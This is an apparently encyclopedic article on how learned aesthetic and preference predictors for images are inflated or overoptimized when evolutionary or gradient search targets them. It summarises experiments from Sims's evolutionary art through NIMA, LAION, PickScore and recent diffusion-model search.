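# Overoptimization of learned aesthetic and taste predictors in evolutionary and gradient search

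## What is a learned predictor of taste, and what does it mean to overoptimize one?

A taste predictor is a machine-learning model that outputs a number estimating how much people would like an item, such as a picture, a melody or a poem. Developers train it on ratings or choices that people have already made, and it can then score millions of new items. Some users sort collections or compare image generators with it. Others use it to guide a generative search, in which a computer produces many candidates and works towards higher scores. They use a predictor because a person who has to judge every candidate tires within a few rounds. The number that the search pushes up is the proxy score. It stands in for the true judgement, which is the verdict of people who look at the result, and the two can differ.

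### Learning from ratings

Most of the work concerns images, and much of it goes back to the Aesthetic Visual Analysis dataset (AVA). AVA holds about 255,000 pictures from DPChallenge, a website where amateur photographers enter themed contests and rate one another's entries from 1 to 10. A typical picture has about 200 ratings. In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) took a neural network trained to recognise objects and replaced its last layer with ten outputs, one for each possible rating. The outputs add up to 1, so they form a predicted distribution of ratings, and its mean is the photo's score.

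Training compares the predicted spread of votes with the real one. Let P(k) be the real share of votes at mark k or below, and Q(k) the predicted share. The error, called the "earth mover's distance", is the square root of the average of (P(k) − Q(k))² over the ten marks. If a vote belongs at 7, the network is penalised more for placing it at 2 than at 8, which an ordinary classification error would not do.

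On photos outside the training set, the best version of NIMA ranked pictures in an order that correlated with the voters' order at 0.61, where 1 would be the same order and 0 no relation. That is accurate enough to sort holiday pictures, but far from reproducing the voters' taste. NIMA was worse at predicting how much voters disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.22, and disagreement tends to be larger for unconventional pictures. Both the average marks in AVA and NIMA's predictions cluster around 5.5, so a search that drives the score to 8 or 9 is moving toward a region where the network had few examples to learn from.

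LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, built a cheaper predictor that became very widely used. As Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explains, it predicts people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Its output is an aesthetic score in the strict sense: it judges the picture's appeal without regard to any text prompt. The model does not process pixels itself. It starts from the list of numbers by which CLIP, a larger model described below, represents the image. The version of the code in pyiqa, a software library of image-quality measures, has five layers, but the non-linear steps between them are commented out, and five linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. The whole predictor therefore reduces to

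score = w · e + b,

where e is the image's CLIP vector, scaled to length 1, and w and b are fixed numbers from training. The highest possible score is b plus the length of w. Nothing in the code ties that ceiling to 10, although the people who supplied the ratings could not go above it.

Schuhmann had tried more elaborate networks, some with slightly lower error on the ratings, but kept the linear one because its ranking of images looked best to him. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the training data to AVA, a set of AI-generated pictures rated by enthusiasts, and a set of logos rated by 18 volunteers. AVA photos have an average of 210 ratings each, while images in the other two sets have fewer than two. AVA voters also judged how well a photo did within a contest theme, while the other raters gave absolute marks, but the training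 treated both as the same quantity. Among its known biases, the predictor favors realistic landscapes over abstract art. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, still used it to select training pictures for their first version, choosing those that scored 5 or more. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

### What CLIP measures

CLIP is a model that links pictures and text. OpenAI's researchers report in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that they trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. The textbook chapter *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes the training as a matching task. N pictures and their N captions form N × N possible pairs, of which only N are correct. One network turns each picture into a vector, another turns each caption into a vector, and training pulls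 the vectors of correct pairs together and pushes the rest apart.

The CLIP score of a picture and a text is the similarity of their two vectors, and it measures how relevant the picture is to the text. A dull photograph of a cat can match the words "a cat" as well as a beautiful one, and CLIP's training included no judgements about which was nicer. CLIP's vectors do carry information about style and composition, so a linear model trained on ratings can extract an aesthetic score from them. The CLIP score alone is not based on ratings, though people often use it to steer image search.

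### Learning from choices

A rating out of ten is an awkward thing to ask for, because one person's 6 is another's 8. Choosing between two pictures is easier. To turn choices into scores, researchers give each image a number r and assume that the chance of a person picking image A over image B depends on the gap between their numbers:

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

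This is the Bradley–Terry model. When two images have equal scores, it predicts that each is equally likely to be chosen. When the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring image about 73 per cent of the time, and when they differ by 3, about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this model. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions, and the scores have no natural zero or maximum.

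Three such models recur in the research, and they differ mainly in whose choices they learned from. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023, *ImageReward*) asked trained annotators to rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 comparisons for ImageReward. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023, *Pick-a-Pic*) built a free web application where people generated pictures from their own prompts and clicked on the better of two. They trained PickScore on 583,747 of these examples, counting a tie as half a vote for each picture. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023, *Human Preference Score v2*) collected 798,090 choices from a hired team for HPSv2. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP trained further on preferences. All three models take the prompt as well as the picture, so their scores mix appeal with relevance to the prompt.

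The table gives the percentage of human choices that each scorer predicted correctly. The Pick-a-Pic column comes from Kirstain and colleagues, and the other two columns come from Wu and colleagues.

| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic test set | ImageReward test set | HPSv2 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 60.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 |
| LAION predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 |
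| PickScore | 70.5 | 62.9 | 79.8 |
| HPSv2 | – | 65.7 | 83.3 |
| Another person | 68.0 | 65.3 | 78.1 |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent in the second and third columns, and 56.8 in the first because of how Kirstain and colleagues credit ties. The LAION predictor thus did no better than chance on Pick-a-Pic. It did much better on the HPSv2 set, probably because the pictures there came from nine generators of very unequal quality; Wu and colleagues found that people also agree more when the gap in quality is wide. Each preference model roughly matches or beats a second person on the test set drawn from its own data, but ImageReward falls short of the second person on both other sets, and PickScore does so on ImageReward's. The human "experts" on Pick-a-Pic were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they did not know what the user had wanted. None of the test sets contains images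 already optimized against these preference models, which is the case that matters in a search.

Newer predictors use the same approach with more data. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) learned from 1.17 million comparisons and represents each score as a bell curve, which can be wide for a picture that annotators might disagree about. All these models pool many people's tastes into one average. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead fits separate preferences for 631 of the most active Pick-a-Pic users.

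### What a search changes, and how

The most direct way to search for an image is to vary its pixels, but a small colour image of 256 by 144 pixels has 110,592 adjustable numbers, and nearly all settings of them look like static. Evolutionary artists have often varied drawing programs instead, such as a formula that turns the position of each point into a colour, or a list of brushstrokes. The program then limits the kinds of picture the search can produce.

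A trained generator limits the search in a different way. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network (the generator) turns a random list of numbers into a picture while a second learns to distinguish those pictures from real ones, and the two improve by competing. The list of numbers is called a latent code, and after training, small changes to it produce related pictures. Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, trained a GAN on 81,444 artworks and searched over codes of just 100 numbers, where each code yields something that resembles a painting.

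Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, are trained to estimate the noise in a corrupted picture. They generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step, usually guided by a text prompt. A search can vary the starting noise, the prompt, or the model's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) point out in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* that a search over the starting noise must start again for each new prompt, while changing the weights takes more computation at first but then affects every picture the model makes.

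Searching over prompts leaves the generator unchanged. In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to rewrite users' prompts so that the resulting images would score higher on aesthetics. They measured relevance separately with the CLIP score, and gave no further reward once similarity reached 0.28. To limit overoptimization, they also added a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the original.

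Evolutionary search starts with a population of random candidates and gives each a fitness, the number that decides which of them reproduce. Hall and Yaman used 15 latent codes and ran 25 generations. In each generation, they drew parents with probability proportional to fitness, crossed half the pairs by swapping some of their numbers, and mutated half of the offspring. The fitness was the average rating from five people in one run and NIMA's score in another. Either people or a network can provide the fitness because the search uses only the score.

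Gradient ascent calculates, for every adjustable number, how much the score would rise if that number went up slightly, and then moves all of them a small step in the direction that raises the score. This works whenever the scorer and the generator are both neural networks through which one can compute such slopes. *Automated Deep Photo Style Transfer* (2019) adds 10 minus the NIMA score to the error that its optimizer minimises. Using gradients can be much faster than reinforcement learning, which tries outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Clark and colleagues used gradients to raise LAION scores more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement learning method had.

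Best-of-n, the simplest method, draws n samples, scores them all and keeps the top one. Xu and colleagues illustrate ImageReward with the best of 64. Even with such a mild search, the results depend on the scorer. Kirstain and colleagues had people compare pictures selected by different scorers. People preferred PickScore's selections to the generator's ordinary output 71.4 per cent of the time, and to the LAION predictor's selections 85.1 per cent of the time. The comparison is indirect, but it suggests that picking by the aesthetic score did worse than not picking at all.

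### Inflation and overoptimization

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Among ordinary photographs, predicted scores correlate loosely with how much people like the images. A search selects only for the score, so this correlation may not hold for the images it finds. Machine-learning researchers often call the outcome reward hacking, which Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define as a loss in the true objective that comes from optimizing an imperfect proxy.

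Score inflation is when the proxy score rises by more than the true judgement does, while overoptimization is when the proxy score is still rising but the true judgement is falling. The following invented figures show the difference, with both scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Stage of the search (invented data) | Proxy score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Early | 6.0 | 5.9 |
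| Middle | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Late | 8.6 | 5.4 |

Up to the early stage, the proxy score and people's ratings both rise by 0.8, so the predictor is working as intended. Between the early and middle stages, the proxy score rises by 1.2 and ratings by only 0.3. This is inflation, but the pictures are still getting better, and stopping the search when inflation began would have meant missing that improvement. From the middle to the late stage, ratings fall by 0.8 while the proxy score rises another 1.4, which is overoptimization. The late pictures are still rated higher than the starting ones, 5.4 to 5.1, so an experimenter who compared only the first and last rows would report a modest success and miss the decline.

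Measuring inflation requires a common scale, which the pairwise models lack, but the Bradley–Terry formula can help by converting score differences into predicted choice rates. If a search raises an image's score by 2, the formula predicts that people will choose the new image over the old one about 88 per cent of the time. If they choose it only 60 per cent of the time, the score has inflated. Overoptimization is easier to detect because only the direction of change matters, but detecting it still requires a held-out judge, either a person or a scorer that the search never optimized, to evaluate images at several points during the search.

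Describing those points requires a measure of optimization pressure, which is how hard the search has pushed. Experimenters use the number of candidates tried, the number of steps taken, the proxy score gained, or the KL divergence. These measures have no simple conversion between them. For example, a hundred gradient steps can move an image much further from its starting point than picking the best of a hundred random draws.

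## What happened when evolutionary art replaced the human selector with a trained critic?

In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims showed that people could breed pictures without knowing how the pictures were made. The computer drew a grid of images, each from a random formula that set the colour at every position, and the user picked the ones they liked. The program then filled the next grid by randomly altering the formulas of the chosen images or swapping parts between two of them. Complex images often took 10 to 40 rounds. The user's choices determined fitness directly, so there was no proxy score to overoptimize.

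*Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics* (2020) names user fatigue and small populations as weaknesses of this method. Machado, Romero and Manaris observe in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics* that tired users judge less consistently, and that people who have seen too much of one kind of image may start to choose novelty over beauty. Sims had already suggested saving users' choices and building a system to learn from them what makes an image succeed, though he expected this to be difficult.

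In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) trained neural networks of five different designs on a user's choices from interactive sessions, so that a network could take over the selecting. The networks learned their training images but did poorly on others. According to a later summary by Machado and colleagues, the best network had an error of 0.20 on test images, while random guesses with the same spread of ratings as the training set would have had an error of 0.24.

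This failure is simpler than overoptimization, because the network's scores had little to do with the user's taste even before any search began. Machado and colleagues say the task was so hard because users rate inconsistently and a few sessions cannot cover everything an evolutionary program can draw. They add that a network that copied the user perfectly would probably lead the search back to pictures like those the user had already bred.

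### Paintings against evolved images

Machado, Romero and Manaris therefore trained their network on an easier task, telling paintings by known artists apart from images made by their own program. Because the origin of every image is known, the training needs no human judgements of quality, so the resulting critic is not a taste predictor. The team hoped that a fixed collection of admired paintings would still keep the search close to what people find beautiful.

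Their procedure, which they describe as an arms race, goes as follows.

1. Collect 3,322 images of works by artists such as Cézanne, Klee and Picasso, and generate 3,500 random images with the evolutionary program.
2. Train a network to tell the two sets apart.
3. Evolve 50 generations of 50 images, giving the highest fitness to those that the network most confidently classifies as paintings.
4. Add the new images to the program's side of the training set, and return to step 2.

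The network that guided evolution did not work from pixels. It received 41 measurements of each image, including the average and spread of its colours and how well the file compresses, which is a rough gauge of visual complexity. It had two outputs between 0 and 1, one for "painting" (O₁) and one for "made by the program" (O₂), and the team combined them into

fitness = 10 × ((1 + O₁ − O₂) / 2)².

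An image with outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 4.9, and any image that scores higher counts as a painting. During training the team ignored errors smaller than 0.3 so that the outputs would not all settle at 0 or 1. If they had, near misses would have scored the same as hopeless images, and evolution could not have favored them.

The first network's design averaged only 3.7 errors on 682 ordinary test images. Yet by the fourth generation, evolution had produced an image that the network classified as a painting, and by the tenth, the best image scored above 9 out of 10. The random images had been either very simple or close to pure noise, while most paintings are in between. Medium complexity was therefore enough to separate the two sets, and the search produced images of medium complexity.

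Machado and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary classifier that uses only two measurements. In their example, paintings cluster around the point (4, 3) and the program's images around (6, 4). The rule "a painting has a first value of 5.5 or less" separates them perfectly, but it also accepts (0, 10), which is more than three times as far from the paintings as the program's original images were. The first value was enough to separate the two groups, so training did not need to limit the second. If the search then produces images with a first value near 1, retraining may change the rule to "between 2.5 and 5.5", but the second value can still be anything.

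The team ran eleven rounds of evolution, and in every one the search found images that the latest network accepted, although retraining made this slower. All rounds began from the same random population, whose best image scored 0.55 with the first network and 0.01 with the eleventh. In the eleventh round, the top score stayed below 0.5 for fifteen generations, jumped to 6.58 in the next, and finished at 9.97.

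When the team trained the network for a twelfth round, its errors on the training images rose sharply, so they stopped to compare it with five other designs trained on the same images. Two designs used only some of the guiding network's 41 measurements, and their test errors had grown since the first round, from 0.57 to 0.84 per cent and from 1.58 to 2.37 per cent. The other three also measured separate regions of each picture, and their errors had stayed level or fallen. The team attributes this difference to evolution putting pressure only on the measurements that affected fitness. If so, a held-out judge that uses different information is more likely to detect when a search has gone wrong.

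The team also tested the networks from rounds 1 and 11 on three collections that neither had seen. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified as paintings.

| Collection | Round 1 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 masterpieces by other artists | 99.7 | 96.9 |
| 947 paintings found through Google | 96.4 | 90.9 |
| 278 evolved images that people had selected | 18.0 | 10.1 |

Machado and colleagues conclude that the network became better at recognising evolved images without serious harm to its performance on paintings, but the share of masterpieces it rejected rose from 0.3 to 3.1 per cent. The bottom row shows how the first network handled pictures that students had bred by hand and submitted as their favourites. Its error rate on them was 18 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent on its own validation images. No automatic search had targeted the network, so choosing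 pictures that stood out was enough to make it much less reliable.

### Perfect test scores and more than a thousand errors

A larger experiment shows the gap between testing and searching especially clearly. In *Feature selection and novelty in computational aesthetics*, Correia, Machado and colleagues trained a critic to distinguish paintings from images made by an evolutionary program, using 25,000 of each. They kept 5,000 images aside for testing and trained on the rest. At the start of each round, software selected the most useful of 804 measurements. In one version of the experiment, the software started with no measurements and added them ("forward" selection). In the other, it started with all of them and removed some ("backward" selection).

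In the first round, both classifiers labelled every test image correctly. Evolution then produced 1,165 images that the forward classifier misclassified as paintings, and 1,451 that the backward classifier did. Against the forward classifier, the search settled on noisy, intricate, colourful images, and against the backward one, on pale, low-contrast images with noisy backgrounds. Correia and colleagues say that neither kind of image matches the paintings. The program's original images had been mostly simple, so an evolved image could be misclassified just because it was complex.

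The table gives results from four of the eleven rounds.

| Round | Forward: test accuracy (%) | Forward: errors found by evolution | Backward: test accuracy (%) | Backward: errors found by evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 1,165 | 100.00 | 1,451 |
| 6 | 98.38 | 1,755 | 99.96 | 441 |
| 10 | 99.82 | 70 | 99.98 | 484 |
| 11 | 100.00 | 1,184 | 99.98 | 1,458 |

The forward classifier was most resistant in round 10, when its test accuracy was slightly below perfect. In round 11 its accuracy was perfect again, and evolution found about as many errors as at the start.

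If a classifier makes no errors on 5,000 test images, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on images of the same kind is below 0.06 per cent. That bound does not cover evolutionary search, which breeds from whichever candidates come closest to being accepted. A rare misclassified image becomes the parent of many similar ones, and after a few dozen generations the population may look like nothing in the test set. Measuring how well a scorer resists search therefore requires running a search against it and looking at the results, not just checking its test accuracy.

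The team suspects that the errors returned in round 11 because it had replaced old images with newly evolved ones to keep the two sets equal in size, which removed examples the classifier still needed. In *Breaking the Mould*, Correia, Machado and colleagues (2019) kept the old images. They trained a classifier on 26,238 artworks and a similar number of random images, and ran 30 evolutionary searches in each round. The first round produced 38,283 images that the classifier accepted as art, roughly a quarter of everything evolved. After retraining, the second round produced 1,426. In rounds 3 to 13, the last reported, the count varied between 191 and 1,105.

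The search found 1,105 errors in round six, three times as many as in the round before, because that round's classifier still misclassified 28 of the program's images after training. Retraining also changed what counted as art, since the team deleted any real artwork the classifier misclassified and then trained again. Over the thirteen rounds they removed more than 600 artworks, including works by Escher, Malevich, Mondrian and Rothko.

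### Why the artists wanted the errors

The people who built these systems did not see any of this as a failure, because they wanted the program to change its style without human help. An evolutionary art program tends to produce the same kinds of picture repeatedly, and an image that the critic wrongly accepts is usually one that the program has not made before. Once such images join the training set, repeating them no longer earns high fitness, so the program has to produce something else. Correia and colleagues therefore say that fitness should reward classification errors.

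Some of the results may even have been good pictures. In *Breaking the Mould*, the best images from the first round were often dark and noisy, and a few had so little contrast that they looked like a single flat colour. But the team found many others attractive, and one author who saw a selection mistook some for images bred by hand and asked why they were included. The team considered the thirteenth round a real change of style, with more detailed and elaborate pictures than before.

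These are the makers' opinions of samples they picked themselves. No outside panel rated the images at any stage, so there are no independent human ratings to compare with the rising fitness. The experiments establish that a search can push a critic's score close to its maximum with images unlike the paintings the critic was trained on. They cannot show overoptimization in the strict sense, which would require evidence that people liked the images less as the score rose.

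### Critics that evolve along with the artist

The collection of paintings was meant to prevent a different problem. Todd and Werner, who evolved artificial composers and critics together, found that without human influence on the critics, a system "can rapidly evolve its own unconstrained aesthetics" (quoted by Machado and colleagues). The composer and the critic may then agree perfectly on music that no listener would choose. A fixed set of human works gives at least one of the two a reference outside the system.

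Soderlund and Blair, in *Adversarial Image Generation using Evolution and Deep Learning*, studied how many earlier images such a critic needs to train on. The critic was a deep network that learned to separate real handwritten digits from computer-made ones, and the artist was a small program that evolved to draw an image. In each round, the artist evolved until the critic gave its image less than a 1 per cent chance of being artificial. The image then joined the critic's training set. Some critics trained on the images from all previous rounds, and others only on those from the last ten. Soderlund and Blair did ten runs of 500 rounds with each type of critic, and also varied whether the critic was retrained from scratch each round.

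The final critics then scored images from other runs, which they had never seen. Among critics that started afresh each round, keeping old counterexamples clearly helped. Those with a full memory scored the images from short-memory runs as 99 per cent artificial on average, while short-memory critics scored the images from full-memory runs as only 2 per cent artificial, misclassifying nearly all of them as real digits.

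Full memory did not make the critics reliable, however. They gave images from other full-memory runs an average of 62 per cent, where a perfect critic would have given 100. Each of those images had scored below 1 per cent with the critic that guided its evolution, and the gap between the two scores shows why a held-out judge is useful.

Many of the images looked like digits, whereas an earlier system had evolved shapes that a deep classifier accepted as digits but people did not recognise as such. Soderlund and Blair suggest that the difference came from their preference for short programs, which favours simple shapes. They also noticed that the images with the lowest average scores across all 40 final critics tended to be the most realistic. An image that many separately trained critics accept is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them.

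### Object detectors, and errors put to use

People can usually agree on whether a picture shows a face, even if they disagree about whether it is beautiful. Correia, Machado and colleagues used detectors of faces, lips, breasts and leaves as critics in *Evolving Figurative Images Using Expression-Based Evolutionary Art*. Each detector runs a series of checks, and an image must pass all of them to count as a detection. An image's fitness rose with the number of checks it passed and the margin by which it passed them.

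The team ran 30 searches against each of the four detectors. All 120 produced images that the detector accepted, but the team judged that only 19 produced images resembling the object: six for faces, five for lips, and four each for breasts and leaves. These images tended to exaggerate the object's main features, like a caricature or a logo. The rest were mostly abstract patterns.

Widely used commercial detectors that had played no part in the search also accepted several of the false faces, so a second automatic check would not have caught all of these failures. Correia and colleagues think the training examples contributed to the failures. A detector that must find faces in any light and against any background has to accept weak evidence. They suggest that a detector trained only on clear, iconic pictures would miss many real faces but guide evolution better.

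Evolved errors can also be used to improve a detector. Machado, Correia and Romero (2012), in *Improving Face Detection*, evolved images that a face detector wrongly accepted, added them to its training set as non-faces, and retrained it. They did this 30 times, with a separate search each time. On average, the retrained detectors raised 25 per cent fewer false alarms on two sets of test pictures, but found slightly fewer real faces (844 out of 902, down from 852). The test pictures were ordinary photographs, so these results measure everyday accuracy rather than resistance to a new search. Later researchers have tried to fix reward models with similar retraining.

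In *X-Faces*, Correia, Martins and colleagues reversed the aim and looked for realistic faces that a detector would miss. They marked the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth in 200 portraits, and a genetic algorithm pasted these parts onto other faces from the set, blending the edges. Fitness was highest for composites that the detector rejected. Because every candidate was made of parts of real faces, the search could not produce abstract patterns. Many of the results were convincing, if odd, such as babies with piercings. The team wanted to use them as training examples so the detector would learn to recognize the kinds of faces it missed, but left the retraining for later work.

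One experiment compared two detectors, one trained on 200 portraits and the other on those plus 300 more. When the smaller detector guided the search, it stopped recognising the best images as faces within ten generations on average, but the larger detector generally still recognised them at the end. When the larger detector guided the search, the smaller one also tended to miss the images that the larger one missed. The detector with less training data was therefore of little use as a held-out judge, because it shared most of the weaknesses that the search had found.

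## Do people prefer images evolved on a predicted score?

None of those experiments included outside judges of the evolved images, but Hall and Yaman's did. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm twice from the same 15 random latent codes, using NIMA's score as the fitness in one run and the average rating of five people in the other. Then 31 new judges compared the best images from each run with random ones.

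### One algorithm, two selectors

The generator was a GAN whose training rewards pictures that pass for art but are hard to assign to any one of 27 styles. Its pictures measured 256 by 144 pixels, so a second network enlarged them eightfold for viewing. The five raters rated how much they liked each image on a scale of 1 to 10, across all 25 generations, for a total of 1,875 ratings.

When NIMA selected the images, average fitness over five runs rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas it kept rising to the end when people selected them. For the final test, Hall and Yaman paired each of ten of the best images from each kind of evolution with a random image like those in the first generation. They also tested a short search on NIMA's score alone by comparing 20 random images with their improved versions.

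| Searched image | Compared with | Pairs | Judges preferring the searched image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best images evolved on NIMA's score | Random images | 10 | 49% |
| Best images evolved on people's ratings | Random images | 10 | 60% (185 of 310 choices) |
| Random images after a short search on NIMA | The same images before it | 20 | 51% |

Two of the ten NIMA images won clearly, but most of the others tended to lose. The NIMA runs drifted towards blurred pictures with vague outlines, while the human-guided run produced sharper contours and more varied colours.

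The short search is a hill climb. Each step gives every number in the latent code a 1 per cent chance of a random change, and keeps the new code only if NIMA's score goes up. After 100 steps the scores had risen, but judges' preferences varied widely between images. For one image, 77 per cent of judges preferred the new version, while for another only 10 per cent did. Judges tended to like sharper edges and stronger colours more than changes of palette or composition.

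### Did the search break the predictor?

NIMA's score rose while people's preference stayed at chance, which is evidence of score inflation but not of overoptimization. However, the judges saw only selected winners, so the pictures could have improved early in the run and then got worse without anyone noticing. The 49 per cent is also imprecise. The margin of error would be nearly 6 points either way even if all 310 choices were independent, and they were not, because 31 people each judged the same ten pairs.

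That caution applies to the human-guided images too. Hall and Yaman report that their 60 per cent is highly significant (p < 0.001), but their test treats each choice as a separate observation. Eight of the ten human-guided images were chosen more often than the images they were paired with, and ten tosses of a fair coin give eight or more heads about 5 per cent of the time. Hall and Yaman did one human-guided run and never showed the judges its images side by side with NIMA's.

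The human-guided run also relied on NIMA. Both versions used a hill climb on NIMA as the mutation step, and about half the offspring in each generation went through it. By a rough count, the human-guided run compared NIMA scores 18,000 times, almost ten times the number of human ratings. The hill climb had no average effect on preference when tested alone, so it probably does not explain the 60 per cent, though it may have lowered the human-guided result.

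Another detail suggests that breeding helped less than it appears to. Whenever two codes became too similar, the program replaced one with a fresh random image, improved by the same hill climb. This happened 17 times, and the raters placed 14 of the new images above the average of their generation. Hall and Yaman suggest that people enjoyed the novelty. It is also possible that the bred images were on the whole little better than random ones, and that the 60 per cent came largely from picking ten favourites out of 375. The contrast between the selectors still holds, because NIMA's images were also the top scorers of a whole run.

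It is harder to tell whether the search made NIMA's scores unreliable or whether they never predicted which of these pictures people would like. NIMA was trained on photographs, and the generator made semi-abstract art. If NIMA's scores were unrelated to people's liking even among the random starting images, even a gentle search would end near 50 per cent. Correlating the five people's ratings with NIMA's scores image by image would have helped to settle this, but Hall and Yaman compared only the averages for each generation.

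### Technical quality and beauty

An earlier experiment favours the second explanation. In *EvolGAN* (2020), the source of the hill climb, Roziere, Teytaud and colleagues searched the latent codes of several GANs with two scorers. One, Koncept512, predicts technical quality, such as sharpness and correct brightness, and was trained on 10,073 images with 120 ratings each. The other predicts aesthetic quality and, like NIMA, was trained on the AVA photographs. Raters, many of them experienced photographers, compared the results with the GANs' ordinary output without knowing which was which.

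| Images | Search | Preferred when searched on technical quality (%) | Preferred when searched on aesthetic score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | Best of 300 | 83.7 | 47.1 |
| Artworks | Best of 300 | 69.2 | 55.7 |
| Faces | Best of 10 to 80 | 60.4 | 44.5 |
| Mountains | 500 small steps | 73.3 | 42.5 |
| Pokémon drawings | 500 small steps | 55 | 52.6 |

The aesthetic column stays close to 50 per cent, with standard errors of 5 to 7 points where Roziere and colleagues give them. On faces, the best of 10 did no better than the best of 80. The predictor was already of little use when the search was mild, so hard search cannot be the whole explanation.

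Roziere and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how much people agree. Most viewers can tell when a picture is blurred, but they disagree about beauty. The ratings in Hall and Yaman's experiment fit this explanation. One image received marks ranging from 1 to 10, and only one image got the same mark from all five people.

The generators' mistakes probably mattered too. They sometimes produced a cat with blood-like stains on its throat, or a horse fused with its rider, and a scorer can improve the results a lot just by rejecting such pictures. Faces already came out well, and the gain for them was smaller than for cats, artworks or mountains. Hall and Yaman knew about these results but still chose an aesthetic predictor, because they assumed that the effect of art does not depend on technical quality alone.

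Koncept512 failed badly in one case, on Pokémon drawings. After 6,000 small steps, people mildly favoured the searched images (56 per cent). When each step could change up to a seventh of the latent code, people chose the searched images only 37 per cent of the time after 500 steps. When the program drew 20 random codes and kept the highest-scoring one, people preferred the original image in all 24 comparisons. The images it kept were almost uniformly dark.

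That is overoptimization in the strict sense, and it took only 20 candidates. The generator must have produced near-blank pictures fairly often, and a scorer trained on photographs rated them above actual drawings. Small steps from a given drawing seldom led to a near-blank picture. The number of candidates is therefore a poor way to compare optimization pressure between searches that move through the latent space so differently.

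### Learning one artist's taste

If disagreement between people is the problem, a predictor of one person's taste should do better. *Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics*, by Jon McCormack and the computer artist Andy Lomas, tests whether one person's taste can be predicted. Lomas grows three-dimensional forms by simulating cell division under 12 numerical settings. He rated 1,774 images of them from 0 to 10 over several weeks of breeding. A network retrained on 1,421 of these images predicted his ratings of the other 353 with a typical error of 0.72 points. It also matched his labels for the forms, such as "brain" or "worms", 87 per cent of the time. When Lomas relabelled 100 images, he gave 97 of them the same label as before.

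Some of the task behind these impressive figures was easy. In 251 of the images, the form had failed to grow and the picture was black. A simple measure of complexity, based on how well an image compresses, already correlated with Lomas's ratings at 0.76. Evolution also exploited complexity as a shortcut in Machado and colleagues' painting classifier, so a search on the predicted rating might well find intricate forms that Lomas would dislike.

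McCormack and Lomas did not run a search on their network's predicted scores. They built the predictions into Lomas's software, which uses them to sort new forms and map which settings might be worth trying, but Lomas still makes the choices. The predictions for the map are based on the 12 settings alone, before the computer has grown the form, which raises the typical error to 1.88. They also point out that an artist's judgement changes over time, so there may be no fixed taste for a network to learn.

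Formulas that use no ratings have helped people in a similar supporting role. Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack (2011), in *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, used one that favours an image if its offspring have combinations of colour and brightness missing from a large store of earlier images. Visitors to a website and a gallery bred pictures by clicking their favourite of sixteen. For some visitors, one picture in each set came from the formula. For a second group that picture was random, and for a third it was chosen for its distance from earlier ones. Ninety-six people across the three groups completed a survey.

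Users helped by the formula rated the suggested pictures as more creative than the random group did (2.23 against 2.77 on a five-point scale where 1 is best) and their final picture as more interesting (1.89 against 2.34). The p-values were 0.08 and 0.09, which is weak evidence in a survey with six such questions. Ratings of the final picture's appeal barely differed (2.10 against 2.31). Users almost never chose the pictures the formula supplied, so any benefit must have come indirectly, through crossbreeding.

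Kowaliw's team evolved biomorphs, simple branching figures that resemble living things, and found that automatic selection produced results comparable to those people had bred. Correia and colleagues cite this as a success for automatic selection, but the team judged both sets by its own formula for creativity, so the result does not show that people liked them equally. Lehman and Miikkulainen paid people online to select images and found this more cost-effective when a computed aesthetic measure had guided the early rounds.

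### Human comparisons since 2025

Recent generators and scorers are far better than the ones Hall and Yaman used, and several teams have asked people to judge images or videos found by searching with them. These tests mostly measure how well the output fits a request, and none repeats the comparison between a human selector and a predictor in the same algorithm.

*Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (2025) introduces EvoSearch, which evolves the starting noise of a diffusion model and then its partly denoised outputs. For video, the fitness was a learned reward for visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. Hired annotators judged videos for 200 prompts and preferred those from EvoSearch to those from best-of-n and from a method that repeatedly discards weak candidates during generation. All three methods searched with the same reward, so the result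 doesn't show whether people prefer their videos to ones generated without search, only which method uses the reward best.

That second comparison has been made with automatic held-out judges. On HunyuanVideo, a large video generator, picking the best of n videos by the reward lowered the average held-out score across six categories from 47.6 to 45.9. The physical plausibility score fell from 56.1 to 47.6. EvoSearch raised the average to 49.5, but the aesthetic score within that average rose by less than half a point.

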